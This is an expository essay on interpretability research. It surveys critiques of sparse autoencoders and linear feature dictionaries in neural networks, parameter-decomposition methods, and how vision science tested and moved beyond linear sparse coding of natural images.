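Smith's other main objection is that identifying an atom for a concept leaves much of the computation unexplained. Saying that a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature gives some information about the format of the information, but it mostly replaces the original question with how the network computes the feature. An atom that responds to letters of the Arabic alphabet would be quite different from one that also depends on grammar. If a network understands a concept by activating a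 feature for it, one can ask how the feature understands the concept, and so on without end.

A defender of linear dictionaries can stop this regress by saying what activates the atom and what the atom changes in later layers, since this account doesn't require the atom to understand anything. But the explanation is then a circuit in which the atom is one step, so the defender can no longer claim that a catalogue of atoms could be a complete description.

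Researchers often label atoms in isolation by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly, and this also becomes risky. Smith compares it to interpreting a program's loop counter, which has a clear job but matches nothing in the program's input or output. In small language models, he found atoms that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something narrower.

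One reader asked whether any experiment could distinguish a network without linear features from a network whose linear features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that didn't fit the linear hypothesis would be strong counterevidence, and he gave the weekday circles as an example against one-dimensional features. He added that defenders could keep the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature, which he said is common.

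In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to versions in which every atom has a single meaning that people can understand. He finds it more defensible to say that networks compute with atoms whose meaning is left open, but he is sceptical of that too. He grants that people still find SAEs valuable as approximations for exploring and debugging models, but leaves open whether they are worth the resources needed to develop them.

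### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of the safety organisation Apollo Research raised an objection that applies even if every feature is a direction. They distinguish features of the activations, which help to describe the statistics of one layer, from features of the model, which its computations are built around. They argue that a method that decomposes one layer in isolation is likely to find features of the activations. They give four examples.

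In the simplest example, a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes something from them. All the data lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as independent and does not use the curve. The activations still contain the curve because they are transformed inputs. A dictionary fitted to them would therefore use some atoms to represent a pattern that has no role in the network's computation. Real data contain far more such patterns than any network could learn to use.

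Researchers usually reply that they can test a suspected feature by changing it, running the rest of the network, and seeing whether the output changes. Such tests help, but they have to separate what the network computes from patterns in the data. Suppose the network outputs $x + y$ and all the data satisfy $y = x^2$. A dictionary might include an atom pointing towards $(2, 4)$, and removing it would change the output at that point from 6 to 0. The atom seems to matter, but the network's computation doesn't depend on the curve. A more informative test would move a point off the curve, say to $(2, 5)$, and check whether the output differs from what the separate effects of $x$ and $y$ predict. Chughtai and Bushnaq add that interventions hardly distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction close to one.

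Next, suppose the network does use a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 atoms might tile it evenly. The network might instead divide the curve among 100 directions, most coarser than the SAE's atoms but some much finer, at the places that matter most to later layers. Few atoms would match between the two sets, and we can't tell from the activations alone which set the later layers use.

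One commenter answered that analysing a computation at more than one level can be useful, and that a researcher can often work out the network's own division from what happens downstream. That seems right where the SAE's division is finer than the network's, but where it is coarser, information may be missing. For example, if the network places 20 of its directions on a hundredth of the curve, an SAE that tiles the curve evenly with 500 atoms has only 5 there, and distinctions that later layers act on could end up in the reconstruction error.

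The third example is the most likely to affect ordinary dictionaries. It goes further than the green square example, where the pair atom replaced "green" only some of the time. A layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, each as a colour vector plus a shape vector, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Two colour atoms and two shape atoms reconstruct the data perfectly, but so do four atoms for the combinations. Because the combinations need only one active atom per object instead of two, an SAE with four atoms will learn them and have no atom for "red".

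Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that sparsity can also favour the separate atoms, for instance when several features of each kind are present at once. But the network might then be using the combinations, so in either case the sparsest code isn't necessarily the one the network uses.

The best reply is that little is lost in translation. A unit that responds only to colour has weights $w$ with $w \cdot d_{\text{square}} = w \cdot d_{\text{circle}} = 0$. The atoms for red squares and red circles therefore affect it equally:

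$$w \cdot (d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{square}}) = w \cdot (d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{circle}}) = w \cdot d_{\text{red}}$$

Someone who traces the effects of both atoms can see that the unit responds to redness. The commenter who made this argument thought it hardly matters whether the model has a "red square" feature or separate "red" and "square" features, because models don't use human concepts and the job is to translate their concepts into ours.

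Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons. The neurons describe the activations with no reconstruction error, and every feature is some combination of them. They too contain the right information "broken down differently", and researchers could in principle recover the features by studying how later layers use it. But the whole purpose of a decomposition is to recover the features. If that takes information from later layers, decomposing one layer in isolation hasn't worked.

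The commenter reasonably replied that knowing the concepts without their exact structure is far better than knowing neither, and that a list of neuron activations doesn't reveal the concepts. This defence depends on the atoms being readable in practice, which the commenter admitted to often doubting.

The last example concerns the activations inside a layer that receives a number $x$ and has to output roughly $x^2$. The layer has ten neurons, each of which computes $\max(0, a_i x + b_i)$, and its output is a weighted sum of their activations. The output therefore depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations, and changes in the nine perpendicular directions have no effect. But the neurons switch on at different values of $x$, so the activations vary in many directions. A dictionary has to cover all of these directions to reconstruct the activations, and its atoms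 need not include the direction that determines the output.

If the layer computed only one function, one could read the important direction off its output weights. So Chughtai and Bushnaq scale the example up to 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each. The average neuron takes part in 20 functions. A dictionary would probably return many directions near each function's ten neurons. These directions would be active on roughly the right inputs and look almost interpretable, but their connections to the next layer would be tangled.

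Two replies partly answer this argument. First, one reader worked through the small example and found the important direction immediately from the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each neuron. Second, the problem arises when the dictionary is fitted to the neurons inside a layer, as Bricken and colleagues' was. Once the layer has written its result into the residual stream, $x^2$ is a single direction that a dictionary could find.

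Chughtai and Bushnaq don't regard their argument as conclusive. They exempt methods that use information from several layers, though they doubt that any existing one handles all four examples. If a layer only rotates the data, it preserves the unused curve, so a dictionary fitted to the activations before and after the layer would still find the curve. A dictionary trained partly on what later layers do with the activations would still be linear, so the examples count more against how the atoms are chosen than against representing activations as weighted sums.

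### Which colour goes with which shape

The binding problem, which Klindt and colleagues raised with their coloured shapes, arises from adding vectors together. A plain sum gives a red square with a blue circle the same vector as a blue square with a red circle, so a network that can tell the two scenes apart must mark the pairing somehow. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey proposed ways of doing this and work out how several of them would affect a search for features. In the table, $x$ and $y$ are the vectors for two things that belong together in a certain order, and each is a sparse sum of features from the same set of $m$.

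| How the network marks the relation | In symbols | Likely effect on a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A separate slot for each item | $Ax + By$, with fixed matrices $A$ and $B$ | One copy of every atom per slot |
| A pointer to another word | The word's own vector plus $A p_j$, where $p_j$ stands for position $j$ | Atoms for positions, which don't show what is there |
| A shared identifier | $At_1 \approx At_2$ for two words with vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$ | Possibly no stable atom |
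| Products | The matrix $xy^\top$, compressed to the width of a layer | Up to $m^2$ atoms, one per ordered pair |
| Binary codes | $x \oplus P(y)$, where $P$ shuffles the entries and $\oplus$ flips bits | Information that a search for sums may miss |

In the slot scheme, the first scene could be $A(\text{red} + \text{square}) + B(\text{blue} + \text{circle})$. Swapping the colours now gives a different vector. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, $A(\text{red})$ and $B(\text{red})$ are nearly perpendicular, and a dictionary will list them as unrelated atoms. Wattenberg and Viégas call these versions of a feature echo features. For a thousand features, a dictionary would need two thousand atoms for pairs and three thousand for lists of three.

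Such copies could also explain why the direction that best predicts a model's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to each word's vector, so that $t_i$ becomes $t_i + A t_{i-1}$. If $v$ represents toxicity in the current word, $Av$ then represents toxicity in the previous one. When the last word of a prompt is harmless, a linear classifier trained on that word's vector may learn only $Av$. If the model's next word depends more on $v$, removing $Av$ will have little effect, even though the classifier predicted the model's behaviour well.

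Identifiers that mark which words belong together are harder for a dictionary to capture. In experiments, language models treated two words as bound together when their vectors were close in a particular subspace. The vectors need only be far apart for words that don't belong together, so they could be effectively random and differ from one text to the next. A dictionary relies on directions that recur, so it might not find these identifiers at all.

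Products of features create a different difficulty, because a thousand features have a million possible ordered pairs, many of them too rare to learn. A dictionary might have atoms for "inspiring" and "architecture" but none for "inspiring architecture". Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible hint of this in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, which had separate atoms for prepositions in scientific texts and in discussions of poetry, but no general atom for English prepositions.

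The strongest reply is that binding can be additive. The slot scheme is a sum, so a dictionary with enough atoms would reconstruct it well and would miss only that certain atoms are copies of each other. Anyone who found the matrix $A$ could pair up the copies. Wattenberg and Viégas propose this as a test, since a single linear map that matched many redundant atoms would be strong evidence for slots. Even the product scheme is a sum over pairs. A transformer also keeps a separate vector for every word, so "red square" and "blue circle" need not share one, and the problem becomes serious only when a single vector has to hold both objects.

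Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural and rely mostly on idealised cases. They report largely negative results from a search for product codes in the vision-language model CLIP. So binding shows that a plain list of features can't be a complete description, but how serious a problem this is for dictionaries depends on which binding scheme networks use.

### Decomposing the weights

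Chughtai and Bushnaq suggested one possible solution: a network's weights might reveal which features it uses, even if its activations don't. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. This approach is called parameter decomposition, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes it as a search for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use on any one input.

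In the current versions, each component belongs to one weight matrix $W$ and has the simplest form a matrix can have, the product of two vectors:

$$W = u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + u_C v_C^\top + \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. Given an activation $x$, component $c$ measures how far $x$ points along $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by that amount. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remedy is therefore also a linear dictionary, but of the weights.

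Many sets of components add up to the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a procedure they call VPD. For each position in a text, a second network estimates how important each component is, from 0 to 1. Important components must stay on, but the model's output should hardly change when any combination of unimportant ones is turned partly or fully off. Training enforces this with random combinations and with combinations that a search picks to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important components low.

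VPD requires every combination to work. Without that rule, one could invent a separate component for each text in the training data, built to give the right output on that text, and switch on only that one. This would reproduce the model perfectly without explaining it. Under the rule it fails, because the components for other texts may be left on and would spoil the output. For similar reasons, splitting one general component into many specialised ones, as SAEs tend to do with features, should bring no advantage.

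Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million that don't encode the vocabulary. They allowed for 38,912 components. About 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position. In a separate test, they varied the number of available components eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders (dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation), the number of atoms in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

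The components were also useful for studying attention, which has been difficult to do with dictionaries. One pair of components made the model attend to recent words, and its effect was spread over several of the layer's attention heads, the units that researchers usually study one at a time. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this behaviour in all of these heads.

The decomposition is far from exact, though. With only the important components switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training compute. The requirement that unimportant components can be removed in any combination also holds only loosely. A 20-step search for a harmful combination produced a divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and a 320-step search produced a divergence of 40. Some sets of supposedly unimportant components therefore matter a great deal together.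 Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since a search can exploit noise that would never matter in practice. They also don't yet explain how components interact at the nonlinearities, so even a perfect decomposition of this kind would leave out part of the computation.

In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team judged the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. A commenter worried that the method depends on each component mattering for only a few words, but the circuits behind something like deception might be active on many.

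The first results on larger models were mixed. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix from each of three models and tested whether the components were interpretable. They gave a language model five texts, four on which a component was active and one taken from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right 37% of the time for components from GPT-2 small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, which have roughly 2 and 8 billion parameters.

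Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It trains a dictionary of activations alongside the weight components and ties each component to one atom, so the component is on exactly when the atom is active. The most scalable form of the remedy therefore relies on the kind of dictionary it was supposed to improve on. Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone can't settle which decomposition is right, because they don't show how the model uses them on real data. This is the reverse of Chughtai and Bushnaq's complaint. A transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show to be a special case of their approach, did about as well as ASPD on Qwen, scoring 60%. ASPD also drops the rule that unimportant components can be removed in any combination, because the rule brought mixed or negative results, and so it loses VPD's protection against splitting.

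Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, into 442,368 components. GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, is the largest network either group has decomposed as a whole. A simpler technique, which splits each weight matrix into two sparse factors, has been applied to a model with 27 billion parameters, but Cao and colleagues think such methods offer limited interpretability.

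### What happens without the linear restriction

Someone who believes that networks store features nonlinearly could look for them with nonlinear tools. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this can succeed far too easily. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm.

One of their examples is completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm would determine the order in which the names occur, store the result in a variable, and use it to choose the answer. To test whether a network does this, researchers look for an invertible map that turns its activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They replace those coordinates with the values from another sentence, map the result back, and run the rest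 of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the swap counts as a success. The map is normally a rotation or something similar, so researchers are in effect assuming that the variable occupies a linear subspace.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. The network must have enough neurons, arranged so that its order of computation can match the algorithm's. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must be able to produce every output. If each input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map is then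 carrying out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network.

They also trained such maps on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly even on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. For the largest model, it scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps followed the model's real performance much more closely.

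This counts against part of the critics' case. Networks may store some information nonlinearly, but a researcher who allows for any nonlinear code can no longer tell a discovery from an artefact of the map. Linear maps are more useful to researchers because they can fail, but that isn't evidence that networks are linear. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because of their training results, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

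Parameter decomposition largely avoids the dilemma, because its components have to add up to the network's weights. One possible check on a nonlinear map is whether it generalises. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map failed on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. Passing such a test would be much better evidence of a nonlinear feature than a perfect score on familiar names.

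## How vision science found the limits of linear sparse coding

Sparse coding has been tested on images for much longer than on network activations. After 1996, vision scientists measured how independent the linear model's coefficients are, whether the parts of an image combine by addition, how well models built on linear filters predict neurons' responses, and what adding more layers contributes. The linear model did badly on most of these tests, though not always because it was linear.

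### What the 1996 model set out to explain

Olshausen and Field began with the failure of principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method simpler than sparse coding. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and its coefficients are uncorrelated. On natural images, it yields patterns that spread over the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble the receptive field of any known cell in the visual cortex. They attributed this to PCA using only correlations between pairs of pixels. Randomly shifting the waves that make up the images destroys the edges but preserves these correlations, so PCA gives components that look the same as before.

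They therefore wanted more than uncorrelated coefficients. Ideally, the coefficients would be statistically independent, so that knowing some of them would reveal nothing about the others. A standard measure of how far coefficients $y_1, \dots, y_n$ fall short of this is the multi-information,

$$I = h(y_1) + h(y_2) + \dots + h(y_n) - h(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

where $h$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The joint uncertainty can't exceed the sum of the separate uncertainties, and it equals the sum only when the coefficients are independent. If a code preserves the information in the image, the last term stays fixed, and lowering the separate entropies makes the coefficients less dependent. A coefficient that is nearly always close to zero has a low entropy. This is how Olshausen and Field got from independence to sparsity.

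Olshausen and Field first tested their procedure on artificial images made from known sparse parts, some of them overlapping, and it recovered the parts. On natural scenes, training lowered the average entropy of a coefficient from 4.6 to 4.0 bits and raised the kurtosis from 7 to 20. Kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are very large. They also mapped each unit's receptive field (where light raises or lowers its response) by presenting spots of light one position at a time, as physiologists do with cells. The receptive fields looked very similar to the atoms, and Olshausen and Field attributed the small differences to the sparse inference.

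Olshausen and Field concluded that two requirements, preserving information and being sparse, accounted for the main spatial properties of simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1). They acknowledged that these requirements did not account for direction selectivity, a preference for one direction of motion, or for cells at later stages, which they described as highly nonlinear. They closed by asking whether the statistical dependence that remained in natural images might explain those cells.

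### The coefficients stay dependent

The coefficients still depended on each other a good deal. Typically, two coefficients are uncorrelated, but the spread of one grows with the size of the other. Zetzsche and colleagues described this dependence in 1999, and Schwartz and Simoncelli soon connected it with a nonlinearity that physiologists already knew from the cortex.

Differences in contrast alone can produce this. Suppose two coefficients are $y_1 = s\,g_1$ and $y_2 = s\,g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $s$ is the contrast of the patch, which is equally often 1 or 3. The average of $y_1 y_2$ is zero, so the coefficients are uncorrelated. But the average of $y_1^2 y_2^2$ is the average of $s^4$, which is 41. For independent coefficients it would be the square of the average of $s^2$, or 25. When $y_1$ is large, the patch probably has high contrast,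 so $y_2$ is probably large too, with either sign. Choosing different atoms doesn't remove this dependence, because the contrast multiplies every weighted sum of the pixels.

Researchers used independent component analysis (ICA) to measure how much a linear code can achieve despite this. ICA looks for an invertible set of atoms, as many as there are dimensions, that minimizes the multi-information. On natural images, its atoms are edge-like patterns much like those of sparse coding. Since the code is invertible, it reproduces every patch exactly. These experiments therefore test the further assumption that the coefficients are independent, and their results aren't evidence against linear dictionaries as a way of reconstructing images.

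In *Factorial coding of natural images*, Bethge (2006) compared ICA with several methods that only remove correlations, including a randomly chosen basis, on patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels. The methods that only remove correlations differed from one another by 5% or less, although their atoms looked completely different. ICA's extra gain was always below 2%.

Earlier estimates of how much more redundancy ICA removes than decorrelation alone ranged from less than 5% to more than 100%. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2008) tried to resolve the disagreement using the same colour photographs that had produced the largest estimate. Its baseline was a random decorrelating basis, whose atoms have no regular structure. On patches of 7 by 7 pixels, this baseline removed 4.07 bits of redundancy per dimension from colour images and 3.13 bits from grey ones. ICA removed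 0.13 bits more from colour images and 0.08 bits more from grey ones, which is 3.2% and 2.4% of its total reduction. The advantage stayed at about 3% for larger patches. Eichhorn and colleagues couldn't find out how the group with the largest estimate had arrived at it, but they calculated that the kurtosis that group reported would allow an advantage of at most 15%.

Eichhorn and colleagues found stronger evidence against ICA when they compared it with a distribution that depends only on the length of the decorrelated vector, not on its direction. This simpler model has two adjustable parameters, whereas ICA has 10,440 for colour patches. Its improvement over the random basis was 0.28 bits per dimension for colour images and 0.29 for grey ones, compared with 0.16 and 0.09 for ICA. Rotating the atoms does not change the simpler model's fit. It therefore described natural images better than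 ICA without relying on the edge-like atoms that made ICA famous.

They also tested independence by shuffling each ICA coefficient separately across patches, which keeps each coefficient's histogram but destroys any dependence between coefficients. They then converted the shuffled codes to the random basis, in which each coefficient is a mixture of many ICA coefficients. If the ICA coefficients had been independent, shuffling would not have changed the distribution of these mixtures. But the shuffled mixtures were almost perfectly Gaussian (bell-shaped), as expected when many independent quantities add up. Their entropies were only about 0.001 bits below the Gaussian value, compared with about 0.1 bits for the real mixtures.

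ICA also did worse than PCA at compression. When Eichhorn and colleagues rounded the coefficients, ICA needed up to one bit more per dimension than PCA for the same squared error in the pixels. Rounding divides the space into boxes, which are rectangular when the atoms are perpendicular, as in PCA. ICA's atoms are oblique, so its boxes are slanted and points lie farther from the centres of their boxes on average. In a two-dimensional example with equally redundant codes, the slant raised the error from 0.42 to 0.99.

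Eichhorn and colleagues considered several ways of counting the gain and found none on which it looked large, which weakens the objection that 3% of a large quantity could still matter to an animal. They concluded that reducing redundancy with linear filters can't explain why V1 cells prefer particular orientations. This undermines a theory of what the cells are for, although the edge-like atoms still resemble the cells. Sparse coding might still explain the preference, since it can use more atoms than there are dimensions and doesn't have to minimise multi-information.

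### Dividing by the neighbours

If a shared contrast multiplies all the coefficients, the obvious remedy is to divide it out. Divisive normalisation does this by dividing each response by the combined activity of a group of neurons. A common form is

$$r_i = \frac{y_i}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + y_1^2 + \dots + y_n^2}}$$

where the constant $\sigma$ determines how much activity it takes before the responses start to level off. With many coefficients, the sum of squares in the toy example is close to $n s^2$. The division therefore cancels most of the effect of $s$, which no weighted sum could do. Physiologists had already used the same operation to describe how V1 cells adjust to contrast.

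Sinz and Bethge, in *The Conjoint Effect of Divisive Normalization and Orientation Selectivity on Redundancy Reduction*, measured the contributions of the filters and the division together. They compared three sets of filters, each with and without an optimised form of normalisation, on greyscale patches of 15 by 15 pixels. All six codes remove correlations. The table gives the redundancy each code removes as a percentage of what the best one removes.

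| Filters | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured mixtures | 91.0% | 98.6% |
| Centre-surround, as in the retina | 92.9% | 99.3% |
| Edge-like (ICA) | 94.2% | 100% |

Normalisation added 7.6 percentage points to the code with unstructured filters. Edge-like filters added 3.2 points without normalisation and only 1.4 with it. (The percentages are relative to the best of these codes, so 100% does not mean complete independence.) Almost all of the dependence a code could remove was either pairwise correlation, which any decorrelating linear filters can remove, or shared contrast, which is beyond linear filters.

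When Sinz and Bethge optimised the filters together with the normalisation, starting from random filters, they still got edge-like ones. The best nonlinear model of this kind was a linear dictionary followed by a division.

The textbook formula was also inadequate. However large the responses $y_i$ become, the vector of outputs $r_i$ is never longer than 1. The decorrelated responses to natural images have roughly the same distribution in every direction, and such a distribution has independent coordinates only if it is Gaussian. A Gaussian has no upper limit on length, so the formula cannot make the outputs fully independent. In *What is the limit of redundancy reduction with divisive normalization?* (2013), Sinz and Bethge derived a bound on the redundancy that any such saturating operation must leave.

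Sinz and Bethge (2013), in *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images*, found that the dependence left is substantial in practice. Adding parameters to the formula removed much more of it, but the resulting model neurons responded at zero contrast and never levelled off, unlike real ones. Letting $\sigma$ follow the recent contrast worked better. In simulated eye movements over photographs, nearby patches had similar contrast, so a constant that adapted to each neighbourhood came close to the best possible result. Real neurons make similar adjustments. Making the model nonlinear was therefore not enough by itself, because a fixed nonlinearity of the wrong form also left much of the dependence.

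### Objects that hide one another

Division can remove a shared contrast, but it doesn't help when one branch hides another. Bornschein and colleagues compared two models that differed only in how they combine atoms, which are either fully on or off. One model adds the active atoms. The other gives each pixel the value of the strongest active atom there, which only roughly approximates occlusion because it ignores which object is in front. For a typical patch, the occlusive model used four to five atoms and the additive one seven to eight, and the occlusive model's atoms corresponded more closely to visible parts of the image. It also learned many more round, "globular" atoms. An additive model needs fewer of these because two crossed edge patterns of the right strength add up to a blob. Recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice contain far more globular cells than the additive models predicted,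 though somewhat fewer than the occlusive model predicted. Yet the additive model reconstructed the images better, with normalised errors of 0.37 to 0.47 on four example patches, compared with 0.42 to 0.63 for the occlusive model. Standard sparse coding, which can also adjust the strength of each atom, had errors of only 0.08 to 0.12. Adding atoms can therefore reproduce images very well even though it misdescribes how they formed. The evidence from the cells isn't decisive either, because two earlier additive models had produced many globular atoms when researchers set the sparsity by hand.

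### Predicting what neurons do

A resemblance between atoms and receptive fields doesn't show that a model can predict how a cell will respond to a new image. By the early 2000s, the standard account of a V1 cell was a linear filter followed by a simple nonlinearity and divisive normalisation. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk based on a 2004 book chapter with Field, argued that this account covered only a small part of the area. The two published a revised version in 2005 as *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*

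Olshausen's estimate starts with the neurons that electrodes tend to miss: those with small electrical signals (5–10% of the total), those that don't respond to the stimuli presented (another 5–10%), and those that rarely fire (50–60%). Allowing for overlap between these groups, he thought it generous to say that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of V1. In another version of the talk, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, he plots the share of cells studied against the share of variance explained and marks about 85% of V1's function as not understood.

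If the remaining 15% is the product of the two shares, the models must have explained a little under 40% of the variance in the cells that researchers had studied. For one cell that Olshausen shows, the correlation between predicted and measured responses to a natural movie was 0.36, which corresponds to only 13% of the variance. But if 60% of the cells are uncharacterised, they account for 60 of the missing 85 percentage points, and failed predictions for the other cells account for only about 25.

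Those 25 points don't measure the failure of linearity either, since the standard account already included two nonlinear steps. Some of the unexplained variance probably comes from the brain's own activity rather than the image, so no model that receives only the image could predict it. Olshausen cites a study in which the ongoing activity of the surrounding population accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a single neuron's response. He also cites estimates that fewer than 5% of the excitatory inputs to the middle layer of V1 come from the thalamus, the relay from the eyes, and that this input accounts for less than 35% of a V1 neuron's response.

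Other evidence counts against a purely linear filter. Knierim and Van Essen surrounded a small line with a texture of other lines, most of them outside the receptive field of the cell being recorded. The texture lowered the response by 34% on average across 122 cells. A linear filter with no weight outside the receptive field can't reproduce this effect, but normalisation by neighbouring cells can at least produce suppression of this kind.

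Olshausen also explained why physiologists might have overestimated how well the linear account worked. They had mostly used bars, spots and gratings, because there is no general method for characterising a nonlinear system and they could not test every possible stimulus. Even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 grey levels has $2^{384}$ possible images, more than $10^{100}$. He thought researchers also tended to report the data a theory explains and leave out the rest.

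Much of the later progress in predicting neural responses came from networks trained to recognise objects. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used the internal activations of such a network to predict how macaque V1 neurons respond to natural images, and their predictions were better than those of earlier models built from simple filters. Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2021), in *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model*, count this among several successes of task-trained networks in the early and middle visual areas.

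Such a comparison isn't quite fair to the 1996 model. Researchers who use a trained network this way fit a set of weights to each neuron's recordings, whereas Olshausen and Field learned their atoms without any recordings. They wanted to know whether the statistics of images alone would lead to something like simple cells, and a model can be a good test of that even if it predicts any particular cell poorly.

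### Adding layers

V1 also contains complex cells, which respond to an edge of a certain orientation but don't much care exactly where it lies or which side is brighter. A linear unit can't behave like this. If $f$ is linear, then $f(-x) = -f(x)$, so a unit that a bright bar on a dark background excites must respond with the opposite sign to a dark bar on a bright background. The usual model of a complex cell takes two linear filters whose patterns differ by a quarter of a cycle and computes

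$$c = \sqrt{y_1^2 + y_2^2}$$

A grating of strength $A$ and phase $\varphi$ gives $y_1 = A\cos\varphi$ and $y_2 = A\sin\varphi$, so $c = A$ whatever the phase.

Stacking a second dictionary directly on the first doesn't add this ability. If $x = D_1 z$ and $z = D_2 u$, then $x = (D_1 D_2)u$, which is another linear dictionary. The successors to the 1996 model therefore put a nonlinear step between the layers or changed what the upper layer describes.

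In Karklin and Lewicki's (2009) model, the upper units describe how pixels tend to vary together in a region of the image rather than the pixel values, so one combination of units can represent many patches with the same kind of texture or edge. Many of the units behaved like complex cells. The model thus used the dependence that had been evidence against the linear model. Cadieu and Olshausen (2012) modeled natural movies. Their first layer separated what persists from frame to frame, mostly local edges, from what changes, mostly local motion. The second layer learned larger patterns of form and movement.

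Shan and Cottrell (2013), in *Efficient Visual Coding*, used an ordinary linear dictionary in each of two layers. Each layer compresses its input with a sparse variant of PCA, then expands the result by sparse coding. Between the layers, the model discards the sign of every coefficient and rescales its size to follow a Gaussian distribution. Discarding the sign makes the second layer useful. In the toy example, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are uncorrelated but their absolute values are correlated, so a second layer that receives the absolute values can find the relationship with ordinary linear methods.

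Shan and Cottrell trained the model on 62 photographs of natural scenes near Kyoto. The first layer learned centre-surround patterns and then edges, as expected. In the second layer, the compression step grouped nearby edges of the same orientation, much as complex cells do. The sparse units above it were of three types. Some responded most strongly to one orientation throughout their area, some responded to different orientations in different places, as a corner detector would, and about 24% responded most strongly to a particular location, regardless of orientation.

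They compared these units with recordings from V2, the visual area after V1. Anzai, Peng and Van Essen had measured 136 cells there but excluded 18 (13%) from their analysis because they showed no orientation preference. About 70% of the remaining 118 preferred the same orientation throughout. Shan and Cottrell suggested that the excluded cells were the third type in their model and might help to represent contours. The prediction is interesting, but the match rests on maps looking alike, and the share of such units in the model is nearly twice that in the recordings.

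Bowren and colleagues used sparse coding only in the V2 stage of their model. The earlier stages were fixed and applied oriented filters, then the complex-cell formula, then a reduction to 100 dimensions. On top of these stages, they placed either 800 sparse coding atoms or an ICA-type code of the same size, both trained on 400,000 image patches. As they increased the pressure for sparsity, some atoms came to resemble curves and corners.

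A linear classifier did consistently worse with the sparse code than with ICA at telling figure from background, identifying textures and judging the angle between two lines. But with enough sparsity, the sparse code came closer to V2's measured sensitivity to texture, and only the sparse code could fill in parts of the input that Bowren and colleagues had deleted. With few atoms available, each has to account for a large piece of the image, so if part of a contour is missing, the best-fitting atom still includes it. Restoring the missing part is useful here, even though it increases the reconstruction error relative to the damaged input.

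These models improved on the 1996 model mainly in what they could represent, and there was much less evidence that they described the brain accurately. Bowren and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on which model best explains V2, and their main aim was to study useful visual abilities rather than to fit neural data.

### Why the field moved on

Three of the reasons for leaving the single linear dictionary were failures of linearity. Linear units can't behave like complex cells, linear filters can't remove a shared contrast, and sums don't describe occlusion. None of these failures required vision scientists to give up dictionaries. They could deal with much of the first two by adding a squaring step or a division between layers while keeping the learned atoms. Olshausen said his next goal was to extend the models of simple cells to V2 and V4, an area further along, in a form that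 would give testable predictions about neurons.

Other reasons had more to do with researchers' goals and what they could compute. Sparse coding learns to describe images, but its objective doesn't reward telling a dog from a cat. Networks trained on large collections of labelled images learn to make such distinctions, and researchers could also compare their later layers with later visual areas. Shan and Cottrell wrote in 2013 that, until recently, most models of efficient coding had explained only one or two stages of vision, and that deep networks had removed this restriction.

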